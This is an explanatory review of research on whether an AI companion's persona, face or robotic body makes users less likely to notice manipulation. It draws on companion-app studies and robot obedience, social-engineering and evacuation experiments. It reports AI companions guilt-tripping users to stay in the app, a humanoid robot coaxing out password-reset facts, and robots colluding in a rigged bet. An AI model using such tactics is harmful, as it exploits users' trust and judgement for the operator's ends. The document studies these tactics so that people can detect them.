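# How an AI companion's appearance and persona affect whether users notice manipulation

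## What the question asks and how noticing is measured

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed for a continuing personal relationship rather than for tasks. Some users say goodbye before they close the app, as they would to a friend, and the chatbot can reply with a plea to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, staged one such exchange with wording collected from apps on the market. When the user writes that they are about to head off, the companion, Jessie, answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

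In that experiment, Jessie was only a name above lines of text. The same plea could come from an animated face that looks close to tears, a small robot with a large head and big eyes, or a character the user spent an evening designing. The question is whether any of those changes would make the user more or less likely to see the plea as an attempt to keep them in the app, rather than as the sadness of someone who will miss them.

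Many people could encounter manipulation by an AI companion. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count of 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025 and puts downloads at roughly 220 million. Replika, one of the older apps, dates from 2017 and gives each user a single companion. Character.AI opened its public beta in 2022, and by May 2026 its users had created more than eighteen million characters. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so companies usually earn more from users who stay longer.

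### Persona, embodiment and manipulation

Embodiment is the form in which a system appears to its user, whether a physical robot, an animated avatar, a voice, or text alone. Persona is the character the system presents, meaning its name, face, voice, manner and claimed personality. Either can change while the other stays the same. Rijo describes a companion chatbot as a large language model combined with a persona definition, a memory store and cues that make the output look like a person's. Court filings about Character.AI listed some of these cues: typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate someone composing a message.

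Humanlike design features such as these invite anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that a more humanlike chatbot raised anthropomorphism in every country they sampled but did not raise trust in all of them. Cuteness is a separate design feature. It can come from baby schema, the set of infant features, such as a large head and big eyes, that people find cute and that make them want to provide care. Customization lets users choose a companion's looks, voice, personality or backstory.

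Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that serves aims its user would reject if they saw them plainly. Jessie's plea fits if its function is to lengthen the session. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) points out that such behaviour can arise when training rewards a model for agreeing with people or when an operator writes a hidden objective into the model's instructions. The definition therefore does not depend on whether the machine intends anything. Sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, is a familiar product of training. Designers use the broader term "dark pattern" for any design that steers users into acts they did not intend.

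Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. If that were right, users could almost never notice manipulation, because influence they noticed would no longer count. The definition also fits poorly with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips like Jessie's plea, which people commonly call manipulation and which a target can hardly miss.

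Manipulation is better defined more broadly here, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than giving reasons. Coercion works by pressure or threat and is usually visible to its target. The border between them is not sharp, and writers who treat manipulation as pressure place it between rational persuasion and coercion. In another farewell from the same experiment, the companion grabs the user by the arm and tells them they are not going. That line is coercive in tone, although the companion cannot physically restrain the user.

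Users can miss manipulation even when the pressure is visible. Every user who reads Jessie's reply knows that it asks them to stay, but they may not recognize the appeal as a way of steering them. A persona that makes the need look genuine could plausibly affect whether they do.

### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Much of the research on humanlike machines measures trust. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, use a standard definition from automation research, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is acting on that attitude, or acting as if one had it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat reliance as behaviour that an observer can record case by case, such as accepting or rejecting advice. Overtrust is a calibration failure in which people trust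 a system more than its conduct warrants. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) discusses it alongside the opposite failure, in which people trust too little and leave a useful system unused.

People often rely on systems they don't fully trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems hallucinate and are terrible at mathematics, but used them anyway because they had no one else to ask at two in the morning. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants considered the robot less trustworthy because of its errors but were no less willing to do what it asked.

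To show that giving a companion a face makes manipulation harder to notice, a study has to expose people to manipulative conduct and find that they recognise it less well when the companion has a face. Finding that people trust the companion more is not enough. The extra trust may be correct if the companion behaves well. It may also be a kind of trust that has little effect on reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the warmth of a conversational AI and found that only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance. Even people whose trust is misplaced can still recognise a particular remark as manipulative.

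A correlation between trust and awareness does not show whether trust reduces awareness. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns at ten set points. Participants who trusted AI more rated dark patterns as less present (r = −.33). But the researchers measured trust afterwards, so some participants may have trusted AI more because they had noticed little.

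### From noticing to resisting

Noticing means recognising that something is steering you. A user who notices may judge the steering wrong, or may accept it as normal for companion apps. A user who judges it wrong may resist, which means not doing what the steering aims at, or may stay in the conversation to be polite. In its taxonomy of manipulation, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes a similar distinction between identifying an influence as manipulative and evaluating it morally. A user can also close the app without having noticed anything, for example because they are late for dinner, and a behavioural measure will count them as resistant.

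Questionnaires given after an interaction can measure whether people noticed manipulation, how they judged it, or both, depending on the wording. In their last study, De Freitas and colleagues asked people how manipulative a farewell message was and, separately, whether its maker deserved a lawsuit. The lawsuit question measures judgement, but the manipulation question mixes noticing with judgement because "manipulative" is normally a word of blame. Someone who recognised the tactic but did not mind it might give a low rating.

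Questionnaire results also depend on whether people knew what to look for. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked participants after the task whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and fewer than one in four of those whom the AI had tried to persuade said yes. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021) told participants in advance to look for elements that could influence their choices, and 59% correctly identified the dark patterns in at least five of nine interfaces. The first study used a live conversation and the second used fixed interfaces, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of telling people what to look for. Still, the 59% figure comes from people who were looking for influence, unlike someone chatting casually with a companion.

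Flagging tasks measure noticing as it happens, so they don't rely on participants' memory. Poonsiriwong and colleagues put a small flag icon beside every message, and participants could click it whenever they thought they saw a dark pattern. This method probably undercounts noticing, since a person can notice flattery and not bother to report it.

Compliance measures record only the user's final choice, not whether the user noticed the manipulation. In the trip-planning task, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than its neighbour, and the researchers scored a booking there as compliance. This is a good test because participants could check the facts and the better choice was fairly clear. But at eight of the ten scripted points, participants only accepted or declined a suggestion, and some who accepted may have liked the idea. Distinguishing this from the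 effect of manipulation would require a comparison group that received the same suggestions without the manipulation.

Time spent after a goodbye has a similar flaw. De Freitas and colleagues counted the seconds, messages and words that followed the companion's reply, but a message sent after a goodbye may be a second, firmer goodbye. Smith and colleagues instead measured belief shift, which is how far a person's stated belief moves toward the AI's hidden objective over a conversation. Records of real chats are limited too, because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, they preserve what users say next but mostly omit private beliefs and later decisions.

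Research on fraudulent email offers a better model. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) gave people forty emails, some phishing and some genuine, and asked how malicious each one seemed and whether they would keep it, bin it or look into it further. This records how each person perceived an email separately from what they would do with it. The study also includes genuine emails, which matter more than one might expect.

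### Telling worse detection from greater reluctance

People who judge whether a message is manipulative can differ in sensitivity, which is how well they tell manipulative messages from harmless ones, and in response bias, which is how readily they call any message manipulative. Researchers who don't measure the two separately can conclude that a warm persona makes people worse at detecting manipulation when it has only made them more reluctant to report it.

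Signal detection theory separates them. Imagine that every turn in a conversation leaves the user with some amount of suspicion. Harmless turns leave little on average and manipulative turns leave more, but the two ranges overlap, because sincere praise can sound like flattery and the reverse. The user flags a turn when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is then the distance between the two averages, and response bias is the position of the threshold. Researchers cannot observe either one, but they can work both out from the hit rate, which is the share of manipulative turns that the user flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless turns that the user flags:

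d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(20%) is about −0.84. The formulas assume that both ranges of suspicion are bell curves of equal width. A d′ of zero means the user does no better than chance. A positive c means the user is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the user is inclined to.

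In an invented example, users of a companion with a plain persona flag 60% of manipulative turns and 20% of harmless ones. Their d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.09, and their c is about 0.29. With a warm persona, flags on manipulative turns fall to 40%. The share of harmless turns that users then flag determines whether d′, c or both changed.

| Persona | Manipulative turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | d′ | c |
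|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Warm, if users grow reluctant to accuse | 40% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Warm, if users grow worse at telling the two apart | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

If false alarms drop from 20% to 9%, users discriminate as well as before and have only raised their threshold for flagging a turn. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ falls by almost half, which means users have lost some of their ability to tell pressure from kindness. Their c also rises in this case, so they are somewhat more reluctant to flag. A researcher who counted only flags on manipulative turns could not distinguish the two cases, because flags drop from 60% to 40% in both.

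The difference between reluctance and lost sensitivity matters in practice. Suppose ten turns in a 100-turn conversation are manipulative. Users of the plain persona raise 24 flags, six of them correct. Reluctant users of the warm persona raise about twelve, four of them correct, so a larger share of their flags is right. Users who have lost sensitivity raise 22, with only four correct. Both groups miss two more manipulative turns than users of the plain persona. A simple warning might be enough to make reluctant users flag manipulation more readily, but it would mostly make users who cannot tell manipulative turns from ordinary ones suspicious of everything.

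Research on misinformation has already run into this problem. *Bad News* is a browser game in which players spread fake news to learn its techniques, and early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report that two of them had reanalysed the available data with methods from signal detection theory. In all but two cases, the game had made people more sceptical of all news but no better at telling true from false. The three authors' own experiment, with 150 Indian participants, found no change in scepticism or in the ability to tell true from false. Other training has improved sensitivity. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised sensitivity (d′) for spotting AI-generated images by 0.36, with no significant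 shift in response bias (c).

Studies of manipulation seldom allow the same analysis. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) did include harmless cases. People rated social media screenshots with dark patterns at a median of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and those without at 0.2. Poonsiriwong and colleagues could have measured false alarms, since each participant saw eighteen neutral turns alongside the ten scripted ones and could flag any of them. But their flagging rate covers only the ten scripted turns, so it measures only hits.

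Even if both rates were known, two practical difficulties would remain. One is that many people flag nothing, and z(0) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a flag to each count of flags and one to each number of turns. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this remedy to the task of telling AI teammates from human ones. With ten manipulative turns and eighteen harmless ones, a person who flagged nothing would then receive a d′ of about 0.25, solely because the numbers of turns differ.

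The other difficulty is deciding which turns are manipulative. In the *AI Watchdog* study, two coders who could not see the script each found a dark pattern in 45 of 51 sampled turns that should have contained one and in two of 99 that should not have. That is good agreement for short scripted tricks. Coders would disagree more about a companion telling a user it missed them, because whether that remark is manipulative depends partly on its purpose.

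There are three competing views of how persona affects whether users notice manipulation. The first is that humanlike bodies and personas lower people's guard, so users would flag Jessie's plea less often if it came with a face than if it were plain text. The second is that people rely too much on machines of any shape, so changing the persona would make little difference to what they notice. The third is that humanlike cues can make people more suspicious, because users have reason to question the motives of a machine that claims to need them.

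## The case that humanlike bodies and personas lower people's guard

Humanlike design may lower users' guard because people respond to it with habits they learned from dealing with other people. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, write that when technology acts like a person, "we perceive it and treat it like a social actor". They regard humanlike design as a dark pattern when a system uses it to claim human qualities, because such claims exploit people's tendency to anthropomorphise. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, warn that users may take humanlike behaviour as a sign of real emotion or intent, which can lead to "misplaced trust, over-reliance, and reduced critical thinking". If they are right, users might accept a request from a companion with a face and an apparent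 inner life when they would question the same request from a plain program.

### How social habits could weaken suspicion

Much of the support for this view comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's "computers are social actors" research, presented in *The Media Equation* (1996). This work shows that people apply social norms to machines even when they know that no human is there, as Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. So a user can know that Jessie is software and still respond to its plea as they would to a friend's.

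Very simple machines can set off these habits. Babel and colleagues mention the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a keyring, which owners looked after obsessively. The example also complicates the view it supports, since a Tamagotchi has hardly any humanlike features. If people respond this way to so little, adding a face to a chatbot that already talks might not change much.

Defenders of the view can answer that the tendency to anthropomorphise varies in strength. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that it is stronger when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when people want to understand or predict something, and when they want company. A companion's name, face and manner all bring humans to mind, and a lonely user already wants company.

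Once users treat the companion as someone with feelings, they have an innocent explanation for what it does. Jessie's plea looks like sadness rather than a tactic. Users may also assume the companion means well, particularly if it has spent an hour listening to them talk about a bad day.

Politeness then makes it harder to refuse. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes an experiment in which 89 students worked through tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then had to switch it off. With 43 of them, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. Those students struggled to switch it off. Reciprocity also makes refusing harder, because people feel they owe something to whoever has helped them.

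Babel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version it cited the count from its computer vision system, and in another it told people it would be happy if they used its guess. The emotional appeal was significantly more influential. The robot's body was the same in both versions, so the difference came from its persona. But the researchers didn't measure whether people noticed they were being influenced, and the emotional appeal was fairly open.

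The last part of the argument is that mistaken suspicion seems worse to the user than mistaken trust. To treat Jessie's plea as a tactic, the user has to think badly of someone who seems fond of them. If they are wrong, they have been cruel, whereas trusting a plea that was a tactic loses them only a few minutes. A user who weighs the two errors this way will want strong evidence before accusing the companion of anything.

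Mistaking a companion's tactic for sadness would make users less able to tell manipulative turns from harmless ones (lower d′), while a fear of being cruel would make them more reluctant to flag a turn as manipulative (higher c). Politeness need not change either measure. Compliance figures alone cannot show which of these effects occurred.

### The argument that humanlike design is itself deceptive

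Babel and colleagues argue that humanlike design can itself be a deception, as well as making users easier to deceive. On the account they adopt, deception can either show something false or hide something true. A human face on a robot is an example of the first, and a chatbot that writes "I think" is an example of the second, because the phrase hides the fact that the chatbot is performing statistical calculations.

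Babel and colleagues grade systems by three kinds of claim, and give a sample line for each. Humanlikeness covers surface features such as appearance, movement and basic social cues. Agency means acting independently towards a goal. Selfhood means having a lasting identity and feelings of one's own. The claims are cumulative, so a system that claims selfhood also claims agency and humanlikeness.

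| Level of deception | Claims humanlikeness | Claims agency | Claims selfhood | Sample line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No | No | No | "Beep. Boop." |
| 1: transparent | Yes | No | No | "I'm just a machine" |
| 2: implicit | Yes | Yes | No | "I'll think about it" |
| 3: explicit | Yes | Yes | Yes | "I love our chats" |

The level depends on what the system claims, not on what the user believes. A silent robot vacuum cleaner stays at Level 0 even if its owner names it. If it says that it loves to vacuum, it moves to Level 3, but if it adds that it is joking and that robots can't love things, it drops to Level 1. Babel and colleagues place Replika at Level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them. Jessie's "I need you" also belongs at Level 3.

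They would make Level 1 the standard for most applications. They accept Level 2 with a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and Level 3 only in rare life-or-death cases, such as talking someone out of suicide. At every level, they want users to consent through a conversation about the system's aims and methods, not a clause in a user agreement.

Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberate, yet they also count as deception humanlike features that designers add without meaning to mislead anyone. It would be better to call those features "misleading", which would still support demanding that designers justify them.

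It is also unclear how many users hold a false belief. *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (Cameron, 2023) discusses the idea that social robots resemble puppets, because people interact with them as if they were social agents and knowingly take part in the illusion. A Replika user might enjoy "I love you" the way a theatre audience enjoys a love scene. But Babel and colleagues cite the philosopher B. Marchegiani, who argues that false beliefs about conversational AI can lead people to apply social norms where they don't belong, and that this can persist even when people know they are talking to a chatbot.

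For noticing manipulation, the larger gap is between misunderstanding what a system is and misunderstanding what it is doing. Someone who believes that Jessie has feelings can still recognise a guilt trip, just as people recognise guilt trips from their relatives. Conversely, users of a Level 1 companion that keeps telling them it is a machine may be no more watchful if they still respond to it socially out of habit. The framework ranks designs by how much they claim, and Babel and colleagues tested no users, so it cannot show that people notice less at Level 3 than at Level 1.

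### Odd requests and open pressure from robots

*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots in the same room as the user were more persuasive than either the same robots shown on video or virtual characters on a screen.

In a 2011 book-moving experiment, participants worked on simple tasks with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. They greeted and cooperated with it in both cases, but those in the same room were more likely to carry out an unusual request and gave the robot more personal space. These differences remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer, so unclear gestures probably don't explain them.

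The researchers varied the robot's location but not its appearance. Their behavioural result also shows only whether people complied with the request, not whether anyone found it suspicious. People may have trusted the robot more when it was present, or they may have found it harder to refuse in person. A companion on a phone isn't physically present, whatever its avatar looks like, so it corresponds to the condition with the weaker effect.

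Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, studied open pressure. They modelled their experiment on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urged people to give electric shocks to a stranger, but replaced the shocks with the boring task of renaming image files for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter responded with a series of prods that began with a polite request and ended with "The experiment requires that you continue."

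In an experiment on obedience, half the participants took orders from a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half took orders from a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, which an operator controlled from the next room. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86% obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot.

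Those figures compare a small robot with a real adult in a lab coat. The two differed in age, status and apparent expertise, any of which could account for the gap. The experiment did not compare a humanlike robot with a machinelike one, so it does not establish that a more human authority gets more obedience.

The study also provides little evidence on whether people notice manipulation less, because the pressure was obvious and participants recognised it but failed to resist. They argued with the robot, offered it compromises and pointed out that they were free to go. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but carried on anyway.

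Members of the same group later compared a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies in *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016). About half the participants kept working under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from how autonomous it seemed, and they suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. The experiment tested the body directly and didn't support the view that humanlike bodies lower people's guard, though it doesn't rule out an effect.

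### A robot that builds rapport before it asks

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, studied something closer to a confidence trick. They followed a model by the hacker Kevin Mitnick, in which an attacker collects information about a target, builds rapport and then exploits the resulting trust. The attacker was iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike face. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the details.

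Sixty-one Italian adults each spent time alone with the humanoid robot iCub in a room that looked like a playroom. The robot began with small talk and slipped in questions about their date of birth, their boss's name, their pet's name and other facts like those websites use to reset passwords. Ninety-two percent answered every question. The participants then had twenty minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50, and iCub gave honest hints to anyone who touched its chest.

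Thirty-seven people found all five eggs. The robot then offered to double their prize if they found one more, but they would lose everything if they failed. It said it thought they should try. All 37 took the gamble, including 16 whose scores had put them in the most risk-averse group, and some touched the robot's chest to accept before it had finished speaking.

Accepting the gamble is weaker evidence of lost judgement than it looks. Sixteen of the 37 people who gambled found the last egg, so gambling paid about €6.50 on average, roughly a euro less than keeping the prize. Participants could not have known the odds. Some were excited that the game would continue, and a euro was not much to give up for another round if they were enjoying themselves.

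The private questions are more troubling, because the answers could help someone steal an identity. But participants rated the questions as unintrusive, at 2.4 on a scale that ran up to 7. Rapport may have kept them from noticing what the robot was collecting, or they may have judged, correctly, that a research institute would not steal from them.

After the game, 62% of those who had gambled told Aroyo's team that iCub had influenced their decision, and another 8% said that it had in some way. So most of them recognised some influence when asked, but the team did not ask whether they thought it was manipulative or had recognised it at the time.

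The experiment can't show that iCub's humanlike body mattered, because every participant met the same robot. Aroyo suggests that its soft features and big eyes may have encouraged empathy. Participants guessed, on average, that it was about eleven years old, so its cuteness may also have had an effect. But five participants said they had felt more open with iCub because it was a machine and so couldn't have hidden motives.

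The thesis also describes an experiment in Japan with a far more humanlike robot, an android double of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Participants believed they were assessing it as a teacher. During the lesson it made socially inappropriate requests unrelated to teaching. Most participants realised the requests were wrong but eventually obeyed. Aroyo used only one android, so the effects of its looks and of Ishiguro's reputation remain unknown. The experiment did, however, examine whether people recognised a problem, and most did despite the android's very humanlike body.

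### Two lamps and a rigged bet

*Scammed By Robots*, a study by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel from the 2025 conference on human-robot interaction, used two robots that looked like desk lamps. They had no faces or voices and communicated by moving. Forty-eight participants bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. One robot acted as the dealer and played against them, while the other acted as an adviser and pressed a button to recommend a card.

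For half the participants, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right in the first nine but wrong in the last, when the bet was double or nothing. Those participants lost everything they had won, and the two lamps turned towards each other and bobbed up and down as if celebrating.

Heimann Saadon and colleagues measured suspicion more directly than the other experimenters. They left collusion out of their questionnaires so as not to suggest it, and interviewed participants afterwards. Of the 24 people who had lost their coins, 18 brought up the robots' intentions, and 16 of those described a joint effort to deceive them. One said of the adviser, "he kind of back-stabbed me". Nobody in the other group mentioned the robots' intentions.

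This result is a problem for the view that humanlike bodies lower people's guard. Nearly everyone followed the advice of a desk lamp with a plastic arm, and only one participant in each group tested its recommendations. Its nine correct answers in a row were a good reason to follow it, and compliance was already so high that a face could hardly have increased it much. The experiment did not vary the lamps' appearance, so it could not test this.

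Participants described the scam after they had lost their coins and watched the lamps celebrate, so we can't tell from the interviews whether anyone had doubts before the last bet, when noticing would have helped. In the iCub experiment, by contrast, people who gambled and lost liked the robot more afterwards than before. iCub had encouraged a risky bet, but it gave no false information and did not celebrate when they lost.

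The study also had no comparison group whose adviser made an innocent mistake in the last round without any celebration. Some participants might have called that a scam too, so it is impossible to tell whether people detected a trick or were ready to blame any machine that had cost them their winnings.

### Trust in the experimenter

The main objection to all these experiments is that participants may have trusted the people running them. Someone who has signed a consent form at a university has good reason to think that nothing bad will happen, and may do what a robot asks because they assume the researchers have approved the request. Cameron similarly proposes that, in general, when people see a robot as benevolent, they are trusting the person behind it.

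Some participants reasoned this way. One person in the iCub experiment said that "the robot behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it". Cormier and colleagues note that people may shift the authority from the robot to a human, in a paper quoted at length in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Asking participants why they complied doesn't settle whether they trusted the robot or the people behind it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) observe that participants in such experiments typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. They could easily say the same if they trusted the researchers.

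Aroyo concedes that the laboratory and the consent form may have made people feel safe, but argues that nearly all social engineering attacks also happen where the target is comfortable, such as at home, at the office or on holiday. This argument fits companion apps well, because a user on the sofa also feels safe and may assume that a company or an app store has checked what the companion can do. If trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it, an operator with a hidden objective can exploit it. However, users may trust a company less than a university, so they could comply with a companion app less often than participants did in these experiments.

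The reply helps to show that people would also comply with machines outside the laboratory, but it gives much less support to the claim that humanlike design makes them comply. Participants can extend their trust in the researchers to any robot in the room, whatever it looks like. The same is true of experiments in which people followed a faulty robot during a staged evacuation. To isolate the effect of humanlike design, researchers have to compare different designs in the same laboratory, where trust in the experimenter should be about equal. Under those conditions, the book-moving experiment found a difference, but it came from the robot's presence, not its looks. The jelly-bean experiment found a difference that came from a claim to have feelings. Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared robots with different bodies and found no difference.

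## The case that people over-rely on machines of any shape

On a rival view, people over-rely on machines for reasons that have little to do with how the machines look. They assume a machine is competent and that someone in charge has approved it. They are often in a hurry, and the machine has usually been right before. If these reasons account for most misplaced reliance, users should miss about as much manipulation from a text-only companion as from one with an animated face, and removing the face would do little to protect them.

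This view rests mainly on automation bias, which *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes as a tendency to defer to automated technology when it conflicts with other information. Checking a system takes effort, and if the system is nearly always right, that effort is nearly always wasted, so people check less. When the system does make an error, they either aren't looking or assume the mistake is their own. Pilots can come to rely on an autopilot in this way without believing that it is fond of them.

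If people give in to Jessie out of social habit, because they treat it as a person, more humanlike cues should make them give in more often. If they defer out of automation bias, because they think the system knows best, signs of competence should matter and a face should add little.

### A guide robot in a smoke-filled hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot that had just proved unreliable. They asked 26 people to follow it to a conference room to read an article and complete a survey. The robot was plainly a machine. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it as brightly coloured, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, red LEDs and white "arms" used as pointers. A hidden researcher controlled it. It guided half the participants efficiently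 and made mistakes with the other half, such as entering the wrong room and circling twice.

Once the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. People who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

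The researchers then ran small follow-up studies with another 16 people. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room during the emergency, with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Even then, most participants didn't leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the dark room. One of these groups had only five people and another had six, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Groups this small can't show how common such behaviour is.

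Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". The researchers also suggested the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Both explanations fit what some participants said. Several mentioned the sign on the robot, which lit up during the evacuation and made it seem more legitimate.

But there are less worrying explanations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Wagner reports that participants rated the emergency low for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. Those who missed the sign weren't choosing the robot over it, as automation bias would require, though the robot may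 have distracted them.

The robot's earlier failure was also a weaker reason to distrust it than it seems. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) pointed out that showing people to a conference room was plainly not the main purpose of an emergency guide robot. Someone could reasonably suppose that a robot bad at finding meeting rooms was still good at finding exits. The robot lost followers only when it made mistakes during the emergency.

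Schneier also asked how robots with different looks would have fared. The experiment used only one robot, so it couldn't test this. It does show that a machine without a humanlike face can get complete compliance. A face could not have increased compliance here, but it might matter where compliance is lower.

Compliance was much lower when the robot was on a screen. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a computer simulation in which a robot first guided people badly, leading them in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. When the emergency began, an animated crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. In an earlier run where the robot gave no message, 78% of participants followed the crowd and about 12% followed the robot. People evidently don't always defer to a machine, particularly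 when they have just seen it fail and everyone else is going the other way.

A single sentence from the robot persuaded many of them to follow it again. When it asked people to follow it "because I know the closest exit", 44% did, although the two exits were equally far away and so this gave them no good reason to prefer the robot's. When it asked them to follow "because I am a robot", 25% did, but the difference from 12% was not statistically significant. The robot's body stayed the same while its claim to know something changed, and a chatbot can make such a claim without a body.

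### Random advice and false memories

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Merced, did vary the machine. They gave people a simulated drone task with twelve rounds. In each round, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

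The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. No one told them which answers were right either, so they could not find out that they were better at the task than the robot.

The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with an animated version of it projected on a screen. Across both versions, the 135 participants reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% in their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often people changed their minds. In the book-moving experiment, people were more likely to carry out an odd request from a robot in the room, so presence may matter more when refusing is socially awkward than when the task is to remember a picture.

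The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how humanlike the robot was. The first version was the animated humanoid, with a face and gestures. The second was a motionless machine with a camera, which spoke the same lines in response to people's choices. The third looked like the second but, after explaining the task, gave its verdicts only in a text box.

| Robot | Judgements reversed when it disagreed | Average rating for humanlikeness (out of 5) |
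|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked | 67.9% | 2.61 |
| Machine that talked | 68.9% | 2.54 |
| Machine that used a text box | 65.1% | 2.30 |

Holbrook and colleagues found that people deferred slightly more to the two talking robots than to the one that used a text box. People deferred as much to the talking machine as to the humanoid, so the extra deference probably came from the conversation rather than the humanlike body. The increase was also small compared with the two-thirds of judgements that people reversed regardless of which robot they had.

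Automation bias can explain this result better than social habit can. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers to match its advice. However, they gave those ratings after the task, and some may have called the robot intelligent to justify having listened to it. Participants were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they weren't following the robot blindly. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that they deferred to the robot because it was a machine. People who are unsure what they saw may give way to any second opinion. In the first experiment, those who reversed a judgement had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't.

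A thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, *Do not fear your robot overlords*, examined whether a robot's looks affect how easily it misleads people. In two experiments, participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details. The statement had supposedly been prepared by a robot that looked human, robotic or like a blend of the two. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the false details misled participants, even when the researcher drew their attention to how much they trusted the robot.

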